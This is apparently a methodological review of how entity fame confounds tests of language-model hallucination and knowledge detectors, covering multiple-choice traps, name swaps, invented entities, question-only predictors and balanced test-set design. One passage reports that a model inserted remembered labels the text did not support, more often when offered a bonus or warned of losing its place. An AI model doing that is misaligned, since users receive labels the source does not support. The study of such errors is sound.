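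#### The reverse condition

In the reverse condition, the right answer is supposed to be the most famous option, the opposite of the trap. But most right answers in PopMCQ are fairly obscure, and when there weren't enough less famous alternatives, the researchers used the baseline version of the question. This must have happened often, because on MuSiQue the chosen option was on average 0.026 more popular than the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular.

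Abdallah and colleagues also report that models answered 29% of the questions they got wrong in the trap correctly in the reverse condition. They treat this as proof that lack of knowledge wasn't the cause. But any change in the options will make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, so the number of changes in the other direction matters too. It can be worked out for EntityQuestions from the published accuracies:

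| | Right in reverse | Wrong in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the trap** | 30.4% | 20.6% |
| **Wrong in the trap** | 14.2% | 34.8% |

When the famous alternatives were removed, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A strong preference for fame would produce the opposite, although the questions that fell back to the baseline dilute the comparison.

The condition with "None of the above" gives a rough estimate of the preference for famous names, because the wrong options differ in fame. Models chose "None of the above", the right answer, 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time. If fame made no difference, each of the three names would get (100 − 11)/3, or about 30%. The most famous name therefore gained about four percentage points, some of which may come from being more plausible. Most failures in this condition reflect a general tendency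 to avoid "None of the above".

### Correcting for fame

Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction called PopDebias, which lowers the probability of each option according to its popularity:

new pᵢ ∝ pᵢ × (1 − b × Popᵢ / max Pop).

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for option i, Popᵢ is the option's popularity, and b is the estimated strength of the bias. A small regression model predicts b from features such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its first choice. The researchers fit this regression on about 10% of the questions, for which they know the right answers. A final step moves the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence but normally leaves their order unchanged.

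| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Popular trap | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Reverse | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| None of the above | 14.5% | 25.9% |

The large gain in the trap is weak evidence that the method removes a bias. The right answer there is always the least famous option, so a program that always chose the least famous option would score 100% without reading the question. Falcon-7B's accuracy in the trap, averaged over the four question sets, rose from 26.5% to 76.2%. This rise is very unlikely to come from knowledge that a bias toward famous options had masked.

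The paper's worked example shows the same problem. The correction changes the model's choice from the most famous option (probability 0.40) to the least famous (0.20). The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so it would make the same change even if the famous option were right.

The baseline's gain may also come from the right answers being mostly obscure. Other multiple-choice questions can show the opposite tendency. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that correct answers consistently appear more often in collections of text than incorrect options do, so a penalty on familiar options could lower accuracy on such questions. A fairer test would mix questions so that the right answer was the most famous option as often as the least famous, and would fit b without revealing which kind each question was.

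Telling models not to rely on popularity changed accuracy by less than five points in either direction. A prompt to think step by step had similarly small effects, which seems to conflict with Lehmann and colleagues' results. But the step-by-step prompt ended with "Answer:", and the standard scoring uses the probabilities of the four answer letters at that point. If Abdallah and colleagues scored it that way, the models could not write any reasoning before answering.

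### Errors that remain when the model knows the facts

Hu, Tong and colleagues check a model's knowledge more directly in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). Their test, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a short biography that fits both scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. In a simplified example from the paper, the candidates are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the physicist described "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The answer is Fermi, but a model might choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity.

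One separate question tests whether the model knows the fact that rules out the wrong scientist, and another tests whether it knows that the right scientist fits the description. The table gives the error rates on all the main questions and on only those where the model answered both of these correctly.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors, all questions | Errors, both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% |
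| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 37.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.3% |

Knowing both facts reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of errors occurred on questions where the model had answered both fact questions correctly. Some of those correct answers could have been lucky guesses, but guessing is unlikely to explain all of these errors. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the others.

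When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning got only 3.4% of the questions wrong. So the models didn't simply misunderstand the task. They seem to have trouble recalling the right fact while comparing two people. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal and GPT-5.2 a little, but Gemini did slightly worse with it.

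#### Fame works the other way

Hu and colleagues expected frequent associations to cause these errors. In their theory, a model follows either a correct path or a shortcut, and if the prompt doesn't change the balance between them, the model follows the one that was more common in training. It is a strong assumption that the prompt doesn't change the balance, because the deciding fact is there to change it.

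They then tested whether the shortcut was simply a preference for the more famous scientist, using a score that combines page views, article length and the number of external links. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions. In all eight settings, models made fewer errors on these questions than on the rest:

| Model | Error rate when the wrong scientist is more famous | Error rate otherwise |
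|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |

Error rates were also lower when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular institution, award or field, not a general preference for famous names.

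The result is good evidence that a preference for famous names doesn't dominate in this task, but the preference may still exist. The deciding fact rules out the wrong scientist, and models have usually learned more about famous people. Einstein is easier to rule out for having formulated special relativity than a little-known physicist is for having held some post. Fame could therefore make the model more likely to choose a wrong candidate but also better able to reject it, and the second effect could be larger. Comparing only questions for which the model has learned both facts would remove much of the second effect and give a clearer estimate of the first.

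These errors are also hard to detect from inside the model. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, three detectors that read activations reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and three that measure uncertainty reached 0.53 to 0.58. These scores are close to those for associated hallucinations in the earlier study of LLaMA-3-8B. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99, but it had the information the model was supposed to recall.

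## Name swaps, invented entities and predictors that see only the question

Balancing a natural question set wastes data. Lehmann and colleagues had to discard most of the usable answers from some models to balance just four features. Researchers who write their own test can instead change only the name, or invent an entity that no model can know anything about. Another option is to keep a natural question set and check how well a predictor does when it sees only the questions.

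### Keeping the text and changing the name

Social scientists now use language models to label texts, for example with the occupation of the person described. The label should come from the text alone. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested whether a famous name leads models to fill in missing details from memory.

They took 995 people with some of the most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia and gave each up to four control names. One control shared the first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was a synthetic name matched on region and gender. They put each celebrity's name and its controls into the same short texts about an ordinary person. Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for instance by describing a plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no information about those facts and mentioned only something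 like joining a choir. The models had to give the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, or answer that they couldn't determine it.

A *memory shortcut* is a label that matches the facts about the celebrity but has no support in the text. The shortcut rate is

P(remembered label, given the famous name) − P(remembered label, given the synthetic name),

with the same text on both sides. The subtraction removes labels that a model would have given to anyone in that text. Wang and Song left gender out of this measure because an ordinary first name already suggests it.

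| Model | Celebrities recognised | Synthetic names "recognised" | Near misses linked to the celebrity | Shortcut rate for occupation, silent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% | 66.0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% | 95.3% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% | 79.2% | 17.0 points |

In the main test, no model followed its memory when the text contradicted it. When the text didn't give the information, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in occupations, ages (14.9 points) and countries (6.8 points) from memory, while the other two models never did. Of the 359 labels GPT-5.6 Luna gave to famous names in such texts, 354 were true of the celebrity, so a check against Wikidata would have passed nearly all of them. Promising a bonus for specific labels raised the shortcut rate for occupation to 29.3 points, and warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place raised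 it to 25.7.

The effect also depended on whether a person's fame lasted. The rate was 30.7 points for people whose page views held up through the year and 7.3 for those with a single month's spike. The difference between the top and bottom thirds by total page views could have been due to chance. Sustained interest is probably a better guide to how much a model has read about someone than a yearly total, because one news event can dominate the total.

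A name can affect a model's answers even when the model's shortcut rate is zero. In another test, the models rated job applicants for leadership from 1 to 10, based on notes that described only their hobbies. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which never filled in a remembered occupation, rated applicants with famous names 0.28 points higher than other applicants, who averaged 1.08. GPT-5.6 Luna rated them 0.22 points higher, but that result did not replicate on the held-out names after correction for multiple tests.

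### What a name swap can separate

Swapping a name holds the rest of the text constant, which balancing can never fully do. But replacing a celebrity with a stranger removes both a familiar name and the facts the model knows about that person. GPT-5.6 Luna's labels were nearly all true, so it had learned the facts it should not have used. The test shows that a name can lead a model to go beyond the text, but it does not show whether familiarity without knowledge would do the same.

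Resembling a famous name did not seem to be enough to produce a remembered label. GPT-5.6 Luna linked 79% of the near-miss names to the celebrity when given the names alone, but those names led to remembered labels in only about 1% of silent texts.

Two of the models claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of the synthetic names, even though the prompt told them not to guess. Some of those claims may be true, because a synthetic name could match a real but less famous person. Wang and Song rejected a name only if it belonged to someone whose Wikidata entry links to ten or more Wikimedia pages.

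The shortcut rate would also miss most errors that false recognition causes, because the scoring compares a synthetic name's labels with the facts about its famous counterpart. If a model mistook a politician's synthetic counterpart for a singer, the label "entertainment" would not count as a shortcut.

### Deleting, neutralising and replacing

Replacing a name is one of several ways to remove its influence, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* warns that these methods are not interchangeable. Deleting "Diego Maradona" from the question about his primary school teacher makes the question ungrammatical, so any change in the model's response may come from the bad grammar instead of the missing name.

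Researchers can neutralise a name by replacing its embeddings, the numbers that represent its tokens, with the model's average embedding. The other words keep their positions, but the model receives an input that would never occur in ordinary use. Replacing the name with another one gives a normal sentence, but the new name has its own familiarity and associations, so the result depends on both names.

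An experiment with phrases instead of names shows why such interventions need a control. It used 91 Scientist QA questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly. Each contained a phrase, such as an award or a university, that pushed the model towards the wrong scientist, and another that pushed it towards the right one. The table compares how often the model named the right scientist, over ten attempts at each question, when these phrases were neutralised and when unrelated phrases of the same length were neutralised instead.

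| Phrase neutralised | Right answers | Right answers with unrelated phrases neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | |
| The one favouring the wrong scientist | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| The one favouring the right scientist | 15.4% | 32.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 27.7% |

Neutralising both influential phrases lowered accuracy by 12 points, but neutralising two unrelated phrases lowered it by 10, so the drop is not clear evidence that their content mattered. The effects were clearly larger than those of the controls only when the influential phrases were neutralised individually.

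Wang and Song replaced each name with a neutral placeholder. This masking removed every memory shortcut, as did a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a name with someone famous. But the reminder also lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, even though the texts made the gender clear. Masking works for labelling because the text should be enough to determine the answer. It can't help with factual questions such as where a person was born, because they can't be answered without knowing who the person is.

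### Entities that don't exist

A replacement name can also be invented. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions that differ only in whether the entity is real or fictional, because question sets from separate sources tend to differ in other ways.

Jung and Gonen (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *PHANTOMBENCH*, inventing 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" make a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human, and pieces of "enteric" and "macromolecule" make the term "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded the 28% of candidates that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as real, but excluding those concepts barely changed the results.

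Any answer that treats an invented concept as real counts as a hallucination. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters had a hallucination rate of 16% when asked whether the concept existed and 33% when asked what it meant. On a sample of invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a wider gap, with rates of 6% and 42%. A model can therefore reject a concept when asked whether it exists, but still describe it when asked a question that presupposes that it does.

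The rates also varied between models, from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. Some of the low rates reflect general caution, because the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

### Do invented concepts predict behaviour on rare ones?

Invented concepts would be more useful if they also showed how models treat real concepts they have rarely seen. Jung and Gonen compared the two across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types and two concept sets. A rare concept appeared at most 15 times in their document collection and a common one at least 500 times. Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare concepts and at 0.31 with those on common ones.

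The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting a spelling mistake. In the median model, 9% of abstentions for invented concepts would have to change type to match the mix for rare concepts, compared with 43% to match the mix for common ones.

This is good evidence that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones for estimating how often a model abstains. It is weaker evidence about particular concepts, because the correlation compares combinations of model and question type. A cautious model abstains more on both invented and rare concepts, which is enough to produce a positive correlation. The correlation with common concepts may be weaker partly because many of the models seldom abstain on them, which leaves little variation to correlate.

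The comparison also measures abstention but not accuracy, although the right response can differ between invented and rare concepts. No model can have learned anything about an invented concept, but it may well have learned something about a rare one, as with the obscure botanist. A model that treats the two alike may be withholding facts it has learned, as we would expect if it relied on familiarity.

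### What invented names can't test

An invented entity is an extreme case of an obscure name with an unknown fact. Fame alone correctly predicts that the model doesn't know the answer, so all invented entities are aligned examples. Many tests combine them with well-known real entities and ask about facts the model has learned about those, which are aligned examples too. A detector that used only fame would score 100% on such a test, but it would fail on the question about Maradona's teacher, because the name is famous and the model doesn't know the answer.

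A model that describes entermolecule chemistry therefore has a clear fault, but declining to describe it shows only that the model can detect an unfamiliar name. The same model may still answer any question about a familiar one.

Some of the invented concepts contain a famous name, which brings them closer to the missing case. For example, when asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York. Models also hallucinated slightly more about concepts that closely resembled a real one (a rank correlation of 0.21) or to which a language model assigned a higher probability (0.19). Resemblance and probability both reflect how plausible the whole phrase is, not how famous its parts are. Sorting the invented concepts by the fame of the names in them would test more directly whether familiarity prompts the answers.

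### Predicting success from the question alone

Whether an entity is invented doesn't depend on which model is answering, so a classifier could learn to detect questions about invented entities without access to the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) examines how far hallucinations on ordinary questions can also be predicted from the question alone, even though the right prediction there does depend on the model.

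A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly can draw on two kinds of information in the activations. Information about the question, such as its topic, would be the same for any model. Information about the model includes whether it has learned the fact. Seo and colleagues want to measure the contribution of the model's information and assume that the two contributions add up:

A(model) ≈ A(question and model) − A(question).

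Here A is the AUROC of a predictor trained on the information in brackets. The probe's AUROC is A(question and model). To estimate A(question), Seo and colleagues pass each question through sBERT, a small encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They then train a classifier on those numbers to predict whether the large model answered correctly. The classifier's AUROC is the *Approximate Question-side Effect* (AQE).

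The AQE was well above 0.5 on all six question sets they tried. The highest was on ParaRel, whose questions cover 31 domains, such as a person's field of work. These are the AUROCs for predicting when LLaMA-3-8B is right on ParaRel, with the test questions drawn either from the domains used in training or from new ones:

| Predictor | Same domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Small encoder, question only (AQE) | 0.83 | 0.58 |
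| Probe on LLaMA-3-8B's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Probe minus AQE | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-3-8B's confidence in a one-word answer | 0.69 | 0.73 |

On the familiar domains, a predictor with no access to LLaMA-3-8B's activations does almost as well as the probe, because accuracy varies greatly between domains, sometimes for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For example, ParaRel lists "physics" as the only right answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics" is marked wrong, though Bernoulli worked in both. A classifier can learn that answers about fields of work are often marked wrong, but this doesn't help it in a domain it has never seen, and both predictors do much worse there. The same happens with LLaMA-3-70B, where the AQE falls from 0.86 to 0.53 and the probe from 0.90 to 0.69.

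Confidence in a one-word answer holds up better than the probe and beats it on new domains. Seo and colleagues suggest that a few output probabilities can hold fewer details about the question than thousands of activations can.

A similar problem can arise with individual people. *When the Wrong Key Wins* tested a probe on Scientist QA, which contains several questions about each scientist. The probe's AUROC was 0.73 when the test scientists were absent from training and 0.90 when a random split put the same scientists in both training and test sets, probably because the probe had learned something about particular scientists. The AUROC of the paper's own detector, which measures how the model's preference changes when phrases are removed, was less than 0.01 higher with the random split.

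### Why the scores don't simply subtract

The additive assumption fails even in the simple two-signal example from earlier, where the fame signal was correct on 85% of questions and the knowledge signal on 80%, with independent errors. Suppose a question-only predictor detects fame perfectly, and a probe combines both signals optimally for the training mix. The table gives the AUROC of each on that mix and, without retraining, on a balanced set.

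| Predictor | Training mix | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Fame alone | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Fame and the knowledge signal | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Knowledge signal alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On the training mix, subtraction leaves only 0.08 for the knowledge signal, although the signal alone would score 0.80, which is 0.30 above chance. Much of the signal's contribution overlaps with that of fame. On the balanced set, the difference nearly doubles, although the signal and the probe are unchanged.

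Seo and colleagues found a similar widening on ParaRel, from 0.06 to 0.13, and interpret it as greater use of the model's information once the question helps less. But the example shows that the gap can also widen when the probe works exactly as before. The difference between the scores is still useful for measuring what the probe adds to a question-only predictor on a particular test set, but it doesn't measure how much information the model has about its own knowledge.

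### Does the small encoder register fame?

The method also assumes that the small encoder knows so little that its knowledge is unrelated to the large model's. This is doubtful for fame, because both models learned from human writing, and a name that is common in one collection of text is usually common in another. The encoder may not have learned where Maradona was born, but it could easily represent his name differently from an obscure one.

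Every question in the Explain set has the same wording, "Please give me an explanation about", followed by a name such as Simone Biles, so a question-only predictor can use only the name. The encoder still predicted LLaMA-3-8B's success with an AUROC of 0.69, or 0.62 when it was trained on books, films, music and sport and tested on geography, history, politics and video games. Something in the names carries over between these subjects. It could be fame, but it could also be the length of the name or whether it belongs to a person.

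If the encoder captures fame fully, the AQE includes fame's effect, and whatever the probe adds must come from something else. Otherwise, any effect the encoder misses counts as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. Seo and colleagues did not measure how fully the encoder captures fame. One way to check is to give the question-only predictor each entity's page views as well. If the predictor's score rose, the encoder had missed some of the effect of fame.

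A shortcut based on fame can carry over to new domains, so testing on held-out domains doesn't rule it out. The probe's score of 0.70 on new domains is therefore better evidence against shortcuts based on topic than against one based on fame.

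## How to build a test set in which the confound is broken

Testing a detector on new subjects leaves the link between fame and knowledge in place. To find out whether a detector relies on fame, researchers need questions on which fame and knowledge vary independently. The invented set of a thousand questions can illustrate how to get them. The detector again judges whether a model knows each answer.

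### The claim and its rival

Researchers should first write down the claim they want to test and the explanation they want to rule out. Here the claim is that the detector's verdict depends on whether the model knows the fact, and the rival explanation is that it depends on how familiar the name is. If either is true, the detector would be right on 850 of the thousand questions. On the 150 conflicting questions, it would be mostly right if the claim is true and mostly wrong if the rival explanation is true, so nearly all the evidence comes from these questions.

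In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and found no single right way to choose test examples, because the choice depends on what the evaluation is for. A random sample of users' questions shows how often a detector will be wrong in practice, while a balanced set helps explain why it is right.

### Measuring fame and knowledge separately

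Page views separate famous names from obscure ones fairly well but rank obscure names poorly, so two bands with a wide gap between them are safer than a single cut-off. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) sets its boundaries at 1,000 and 100,000 average monthly views over three years. Using only entities below 1,000 or above 100,000 would put few names in the wrong band, but the test would not cover moderately famous entities.

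The measure of fame must not be calculated from the outcome. *KGHaluBench* adjusts an entity's popularity by a weight for its type, calculated from the average scores on questions about that type. This may help estimate how hard a question is, but it would be a mistake here because the measure of fame would then partly reflect accuracy.

Testing whether a model knows a fact takes more than one answer per question, because the model may guess correctly. Suppose a model that lacks a fact still guesses it 5% of the time. With one answer per question, about 21 of the 425 obscure-and-unknown questions would be mislabeled as known. They would join the 75 obscure-and-known questions and make up 22% of that cell. A perfect detector of knowledge would then score only 78% there and would wrongly seem to rely on fame.

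Asking each question several times in different wordings removes most of this luck. Lehmann and colleagues asked for each figure in three wordings, and Brzezinka sampled five answers about each entity. Combining the two, with five answers to each wording, gives fifteen answers per question. A reasonable rule would count a fact as known if at least twelve are right and unknown if at most three are, and set the remaining questions aside. Results on those remaining questions are worth reporting separately, since leaving them out makes the test easier.

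Asking a question repeatedly won't expose a lucky guess if the model makes the same guess every time. A model that always answers "red" to questions about colour will be right fifteen times out of fifteen whenever the answer is red. To catch this, researchers can replace the real name in the question with an invented one and drop the question if the model still gives the answer that was right for the real name. They should also drop questions whose answer appears in the name, as with the canton of Marseille-Belsunce.

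Grading errors can also distort the results. In Brzezinka's study, the grader, a Claude model, marked about 88% of Gemma-4-12B's explicit refusals as factually correct, so Gemma's accuracy looked the same at every level of fame. Among the questions Gemma answered, accuracy rose from zero for the least popular tenth of entities to 25% for the most popular tenth. In a four-cell test, this error would fill the obscure-and-known cell with questions the model had declined to answer.

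### Equal numbers of famous and obscure names are not enough

To break the confound, the share of known facts must be the same at every level of fame. Sampling evenly across levels of fame doesn't ensure this. The thousand questions already include 500 about famous entities and 500 about obscure ones, yet a detector that uses only fame scores 85%.

Several published designs balance fame alone. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* samples 90 entities evenly from three fame bands, and *Beyond Questions* samples 200 from each of its three. Both designs represent obscure entities well, which helps measure how accuracy changes with fame, but neither makes fame uninformative.

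*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) divides PopQA so that the training and test sets share no entities or question templates but have a similar mix of popular and less popular entities. A detector therefore can't succeed by memorising particular people or wordings. But because the mix is similar, popularity probably predicts the answer about as well in the test set as in training.

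### How many questions the rare cells need

If a detector's true accuracy in a cell is p and the cell has n questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is widest at p = 0.5, where it is ±11 percentage points with 75 questions. Reducing it to ±5 points takes 385 questions. Each rare cell contains 7.5% of the thousand questions, so finding 385 for each cell would mean screening 385/0.075, or about 5,100 questions. At fifteen answers per question, that is about 77,000 answers, although getting one quick answer to each question first can remove many of the common cases.

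Seventy-five questions are more than enough to distinguish a detector that scores 0% in a rare cell from one that scores 85%, but most real detectors will fall in between. Dhar and colleagues cite work that recommends choosing the sample size based on the smallest effect worth detecting, because small samples miss real effects and exaggerate those they find.

Real models can have even emptier cells. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, LLaMA-3-8B answered 5% of questions correctly in the least popular band, so finding 385 known facts there would take about 7,700 questions. Questions about famous people that the model can't answer are easier to find, since they made up 48% of the most popular band. But only 14% of that band produced associated hallucinations, the errors that are hardest to detect, so collecting 385 of those would take 2,750 questions about very popular people.

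These figures assume that every question is independent, which understates the margin of error when several questions concern the same entity. If 75 questions cover 25 people, with three questions each, and the detector's results for the same person correlate at 0.5, they provide only as much evidence as about 37 independent questions. The margin then grows from ±11 to ±16 points. Adding entities therefore reduces the margin more than adding questions about the same entities.

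### Subsampling, reweighting and targeted collection

*Subsampling* keeps 75 questions from each cell and discards the other 700. It is simple, and the resulting set works with any measure, but the number of discarded questions grows quickly with each extra feature. In one extreme case, Lehmann and colleagues kept only 90 of 4,704 comparisons between countries.

*Reweighting* keeps all thousand questions, calculates accuracy in each cell and averages the four results with equal weight. This makes the accuracy estimates more precise for the common cells, but not for the rare ones. Each question in a rare cell also counts almost six times as much as one in a common cell, so a few labelling mistakes in the rare cells can noticeably change the average.

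*Targeted collection* adds questions to the rare cells. The table compares the margins of error when the true accuracy is 50% in every cell.

| Method | Questions used | Margin on the balanced average | Margin in each rare cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | 300 | ±5.7 points | ±11.3 points |
| Reweighting | 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±11.3 points |
| Targeted collection, 385 per cell | 1,540 | ±2.5 points | ±5.0 points |

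Of the three methods, only targeted collection reduces uncertainty in the rare cells, but it can turn question type into a new shortcut. This would happen, for example, if only the famous-and-unknown cell contained questions about primary school teachers. The safest approach is to use the same question types in the same proportions in all four cells, even though some types will supply very few obscure-and-known questions. Researchers should also choose the new questions without looking at the detector's outputs on them.

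### Reporting every cell

A single average can hide very different behaviour. The table shows the share of questions in each cell for which each of four invented detectors returns the verdict "knows". The effect of fame is the share for famous entities minus the share for obscure ones, averaged over known and unknown facts. The effect of knowledge is the share for known facts minus the share for unknown ones, averaged over famous and obscure entities.

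| Detector | Famous, known | Famous, unknown | Obscure, known | Obscure, unknown | Average accuracy | Worst cell | Effect of fame | Effect of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fame only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100 points | 0 |
| Always "knows" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge-based | 85% | 15% | 85% | 15% | 85% | 85% | 0 | 70 points |
| Mixed | 95% | 40% | 60% | 5% | 77.5% | 60% | 35 points | 55 points |

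The fame-only detector and the one that always outputs "knows" have the same average and the same worst cell, so you need the full breakdown to tell them apart. The breakdown also shows that knowledge affects the mixed detector's output more than fame does, which the 77.5% average doesn't reveal. Each effect has the same margin of error as a single cell, so a test with 75 questions per cell can detect the mixed detector's 35-point fame effect but could easily miss a 5-point one.

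The worst cell is worth reporting because a good average can hide a group of questions on which the detector mostly fails. But the lowest of four noisy results tends to be lower than the true worst-cell accuracy. If a detector's true accuracy were 85% in every cell, its lowest measured accuracy would average about 81% with 75 questions per cell and about 83% with 385. A small shortfall in the worst cell is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

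### The shift curve

A balanced set tests one strength of correlation, namely zero. Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, test classifiers over a range of strengths, including the reverse of the one in training. They describe the strength by a ratio, α:

α = P(Y = 1 given Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 given Z = 0).

Here Y = 1 means that the model knows the answer and Z = 1 means that the entity is famous. In the thousand questions, the model knows 85% of the answers about famous entities and 15% of those about obscure ones, so α is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A balanced set has an α of 1, and the reverse of training has an α of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. (The logarithm of 5.7 is 1.73, the weight that the ideal predictor gave to fame.)

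The *shift curve* plots a detector's score, s, against log α. The area under it is the average score over the range tested:

AUSC = 1/(log α_max − log α_min) × ∫ s(α) d(log α), from α_min to α_max.

Sheng and colleagues use the area under the precision–recall curve as the score, but the example here uses accuracy because it is easier to follow. They keep half the examples in each class and half in each group, as in the thousand questions, so that only the correlation changes. The share of aligned examples is then α/(1 + α), which is also the accuracy of the fame-only detector.

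| α in the test set | 0.18 (reverse) | 0.42 | 1 (balanced) | 2.4 | 5.7 (training) | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fame only | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 50% |
| Knowledge-based | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Mixed | 65% | 70% | 77.5% | 85% | 90% | 77.5% |

The fame-only curve rises steeply, and the knowledge-based one is flat. The range of mixes has to be symmetric for the areas to give a fair comparison. If the test covered only the mixes from the balanced one to the training one, the fame-only detector's area would rise from 50% to 69% and the mixed detector's to 84%, close to the knowledge-based detector's.

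For these detectors, the area equals the accuracy on the balanced set. This isn't a coincidence. If the detector and the questions within each cell stay the same, changing α only changes how much each cell counts:

s(α) = (share aligned) × (accuracy on aligned examples) + (share conflicting) × (accuracy on conflicting examples).

The four cells therefore determine the whole accuracy curve. The curve still shows at a glance how quickly performance falls, and it can add information when the score isn't a simple average or when each point uses new questions.

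The same arithmetic helps interpret a result from Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), whose *DeconDTN-Toolkit* software builds test sets over a range of correlations. They trained text classifiers on data from two sources, with the positive label about four times as common in one source as in the other. Across five training runs, the score on the training mix poorly predicted the score on the reversed mix. Log α explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on three datasets, but much of that close fit is expected because each classifier stayed fixed while the mix changed. The first finding is therefore more informative.

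A flat curve alone doesn't show that a classifier is good, because random guessing also produces one. Sheng and colleagues tried several ways of removing a confounder from a classifier built on GPT-2. In one task, predicting patients' outcomes from clinical notes with sex as the confounder, one method had an almost flat curve but averaged 0.53, where chance is 0.50. They therefore propose an *adjusted integral*, which is the sum of the score's average distance from its value on the training mix and that value's shortfall from 1. But if a classifier scores highest on the training mix, as classifiers that rely on the confounder usually do, the adjusted integral is exactly 1 minus the area under the curve and gives no additional information.

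The direction of the correlation in training can also matter. When one method was used to find drug abuse in notes from two institutions, it scored 0.86 on the reversed mix after training with α at 0.2, but 0.58 after training with α at 5. Tan and colleagues, who trained in one direction only, advise testing both. For the detector, this would mean training another version on data in which the model mostly knows facts about obscure entities, and checking whether it fails in the opposite way.

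### Checks on related and unmeasured confounds

Dividing entities into two bands can leave some of the confound inside each band. Among famous entities, those whose facts the model has learned may be more famous than the rest. To check for this, researchers can measure how well page views alone separate known from unknown facts within each band. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. Pooling the bands would halve any excess over 0.5, because comparisons between bands cancel out in a balanced set, so an AUROC of 0.60 within each band would become 0.55 overall. If the AUROC within a band is too high, researchers can match known and unknown questions on page views or, better still, use both kinds of question about the same entity.

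Name length, token count, subject area and question type need the same check. Brzezinka chose invented Polish names that token count alone could barely separate from real ones, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57. The models split names into tokens differently, so he repeated the check for all four model families, and no subject area exceeded 0.56. He also drew the same number of real entities from each tenth of the popularity range within each of the four subject areas, which kept differences between athletes and cities from being mistaken for differences in fame.

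Researchers can run a question-only predictor on the finished set to test for features they didn't think to check individually. A score well above chance means that some cue remains, but a score at chance doesn't rule one out.

Tan and colleagues note that subsampling becomes much harder when a confounder has many rare categories, and they call continuous confounders an open problem. For unmeasured confounders, such as a model's true exposure to a name, researchers can report an E-value, as Lehmann and colleagues did.

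### Checks on the procedure

Some measures give a striking result whatever the detector does. In PopMCQ's popular trap, for example, the design guaranteed that errors would favour famous options. Researchers can spot such a measure by calculating it for a coin toss and for a detector that always gives the same verdict. Abdallah and colleagues recognised the problem in their "None of the above" condition, where they called a negative correlation "structural" because the right answer always has a popularity of zero.

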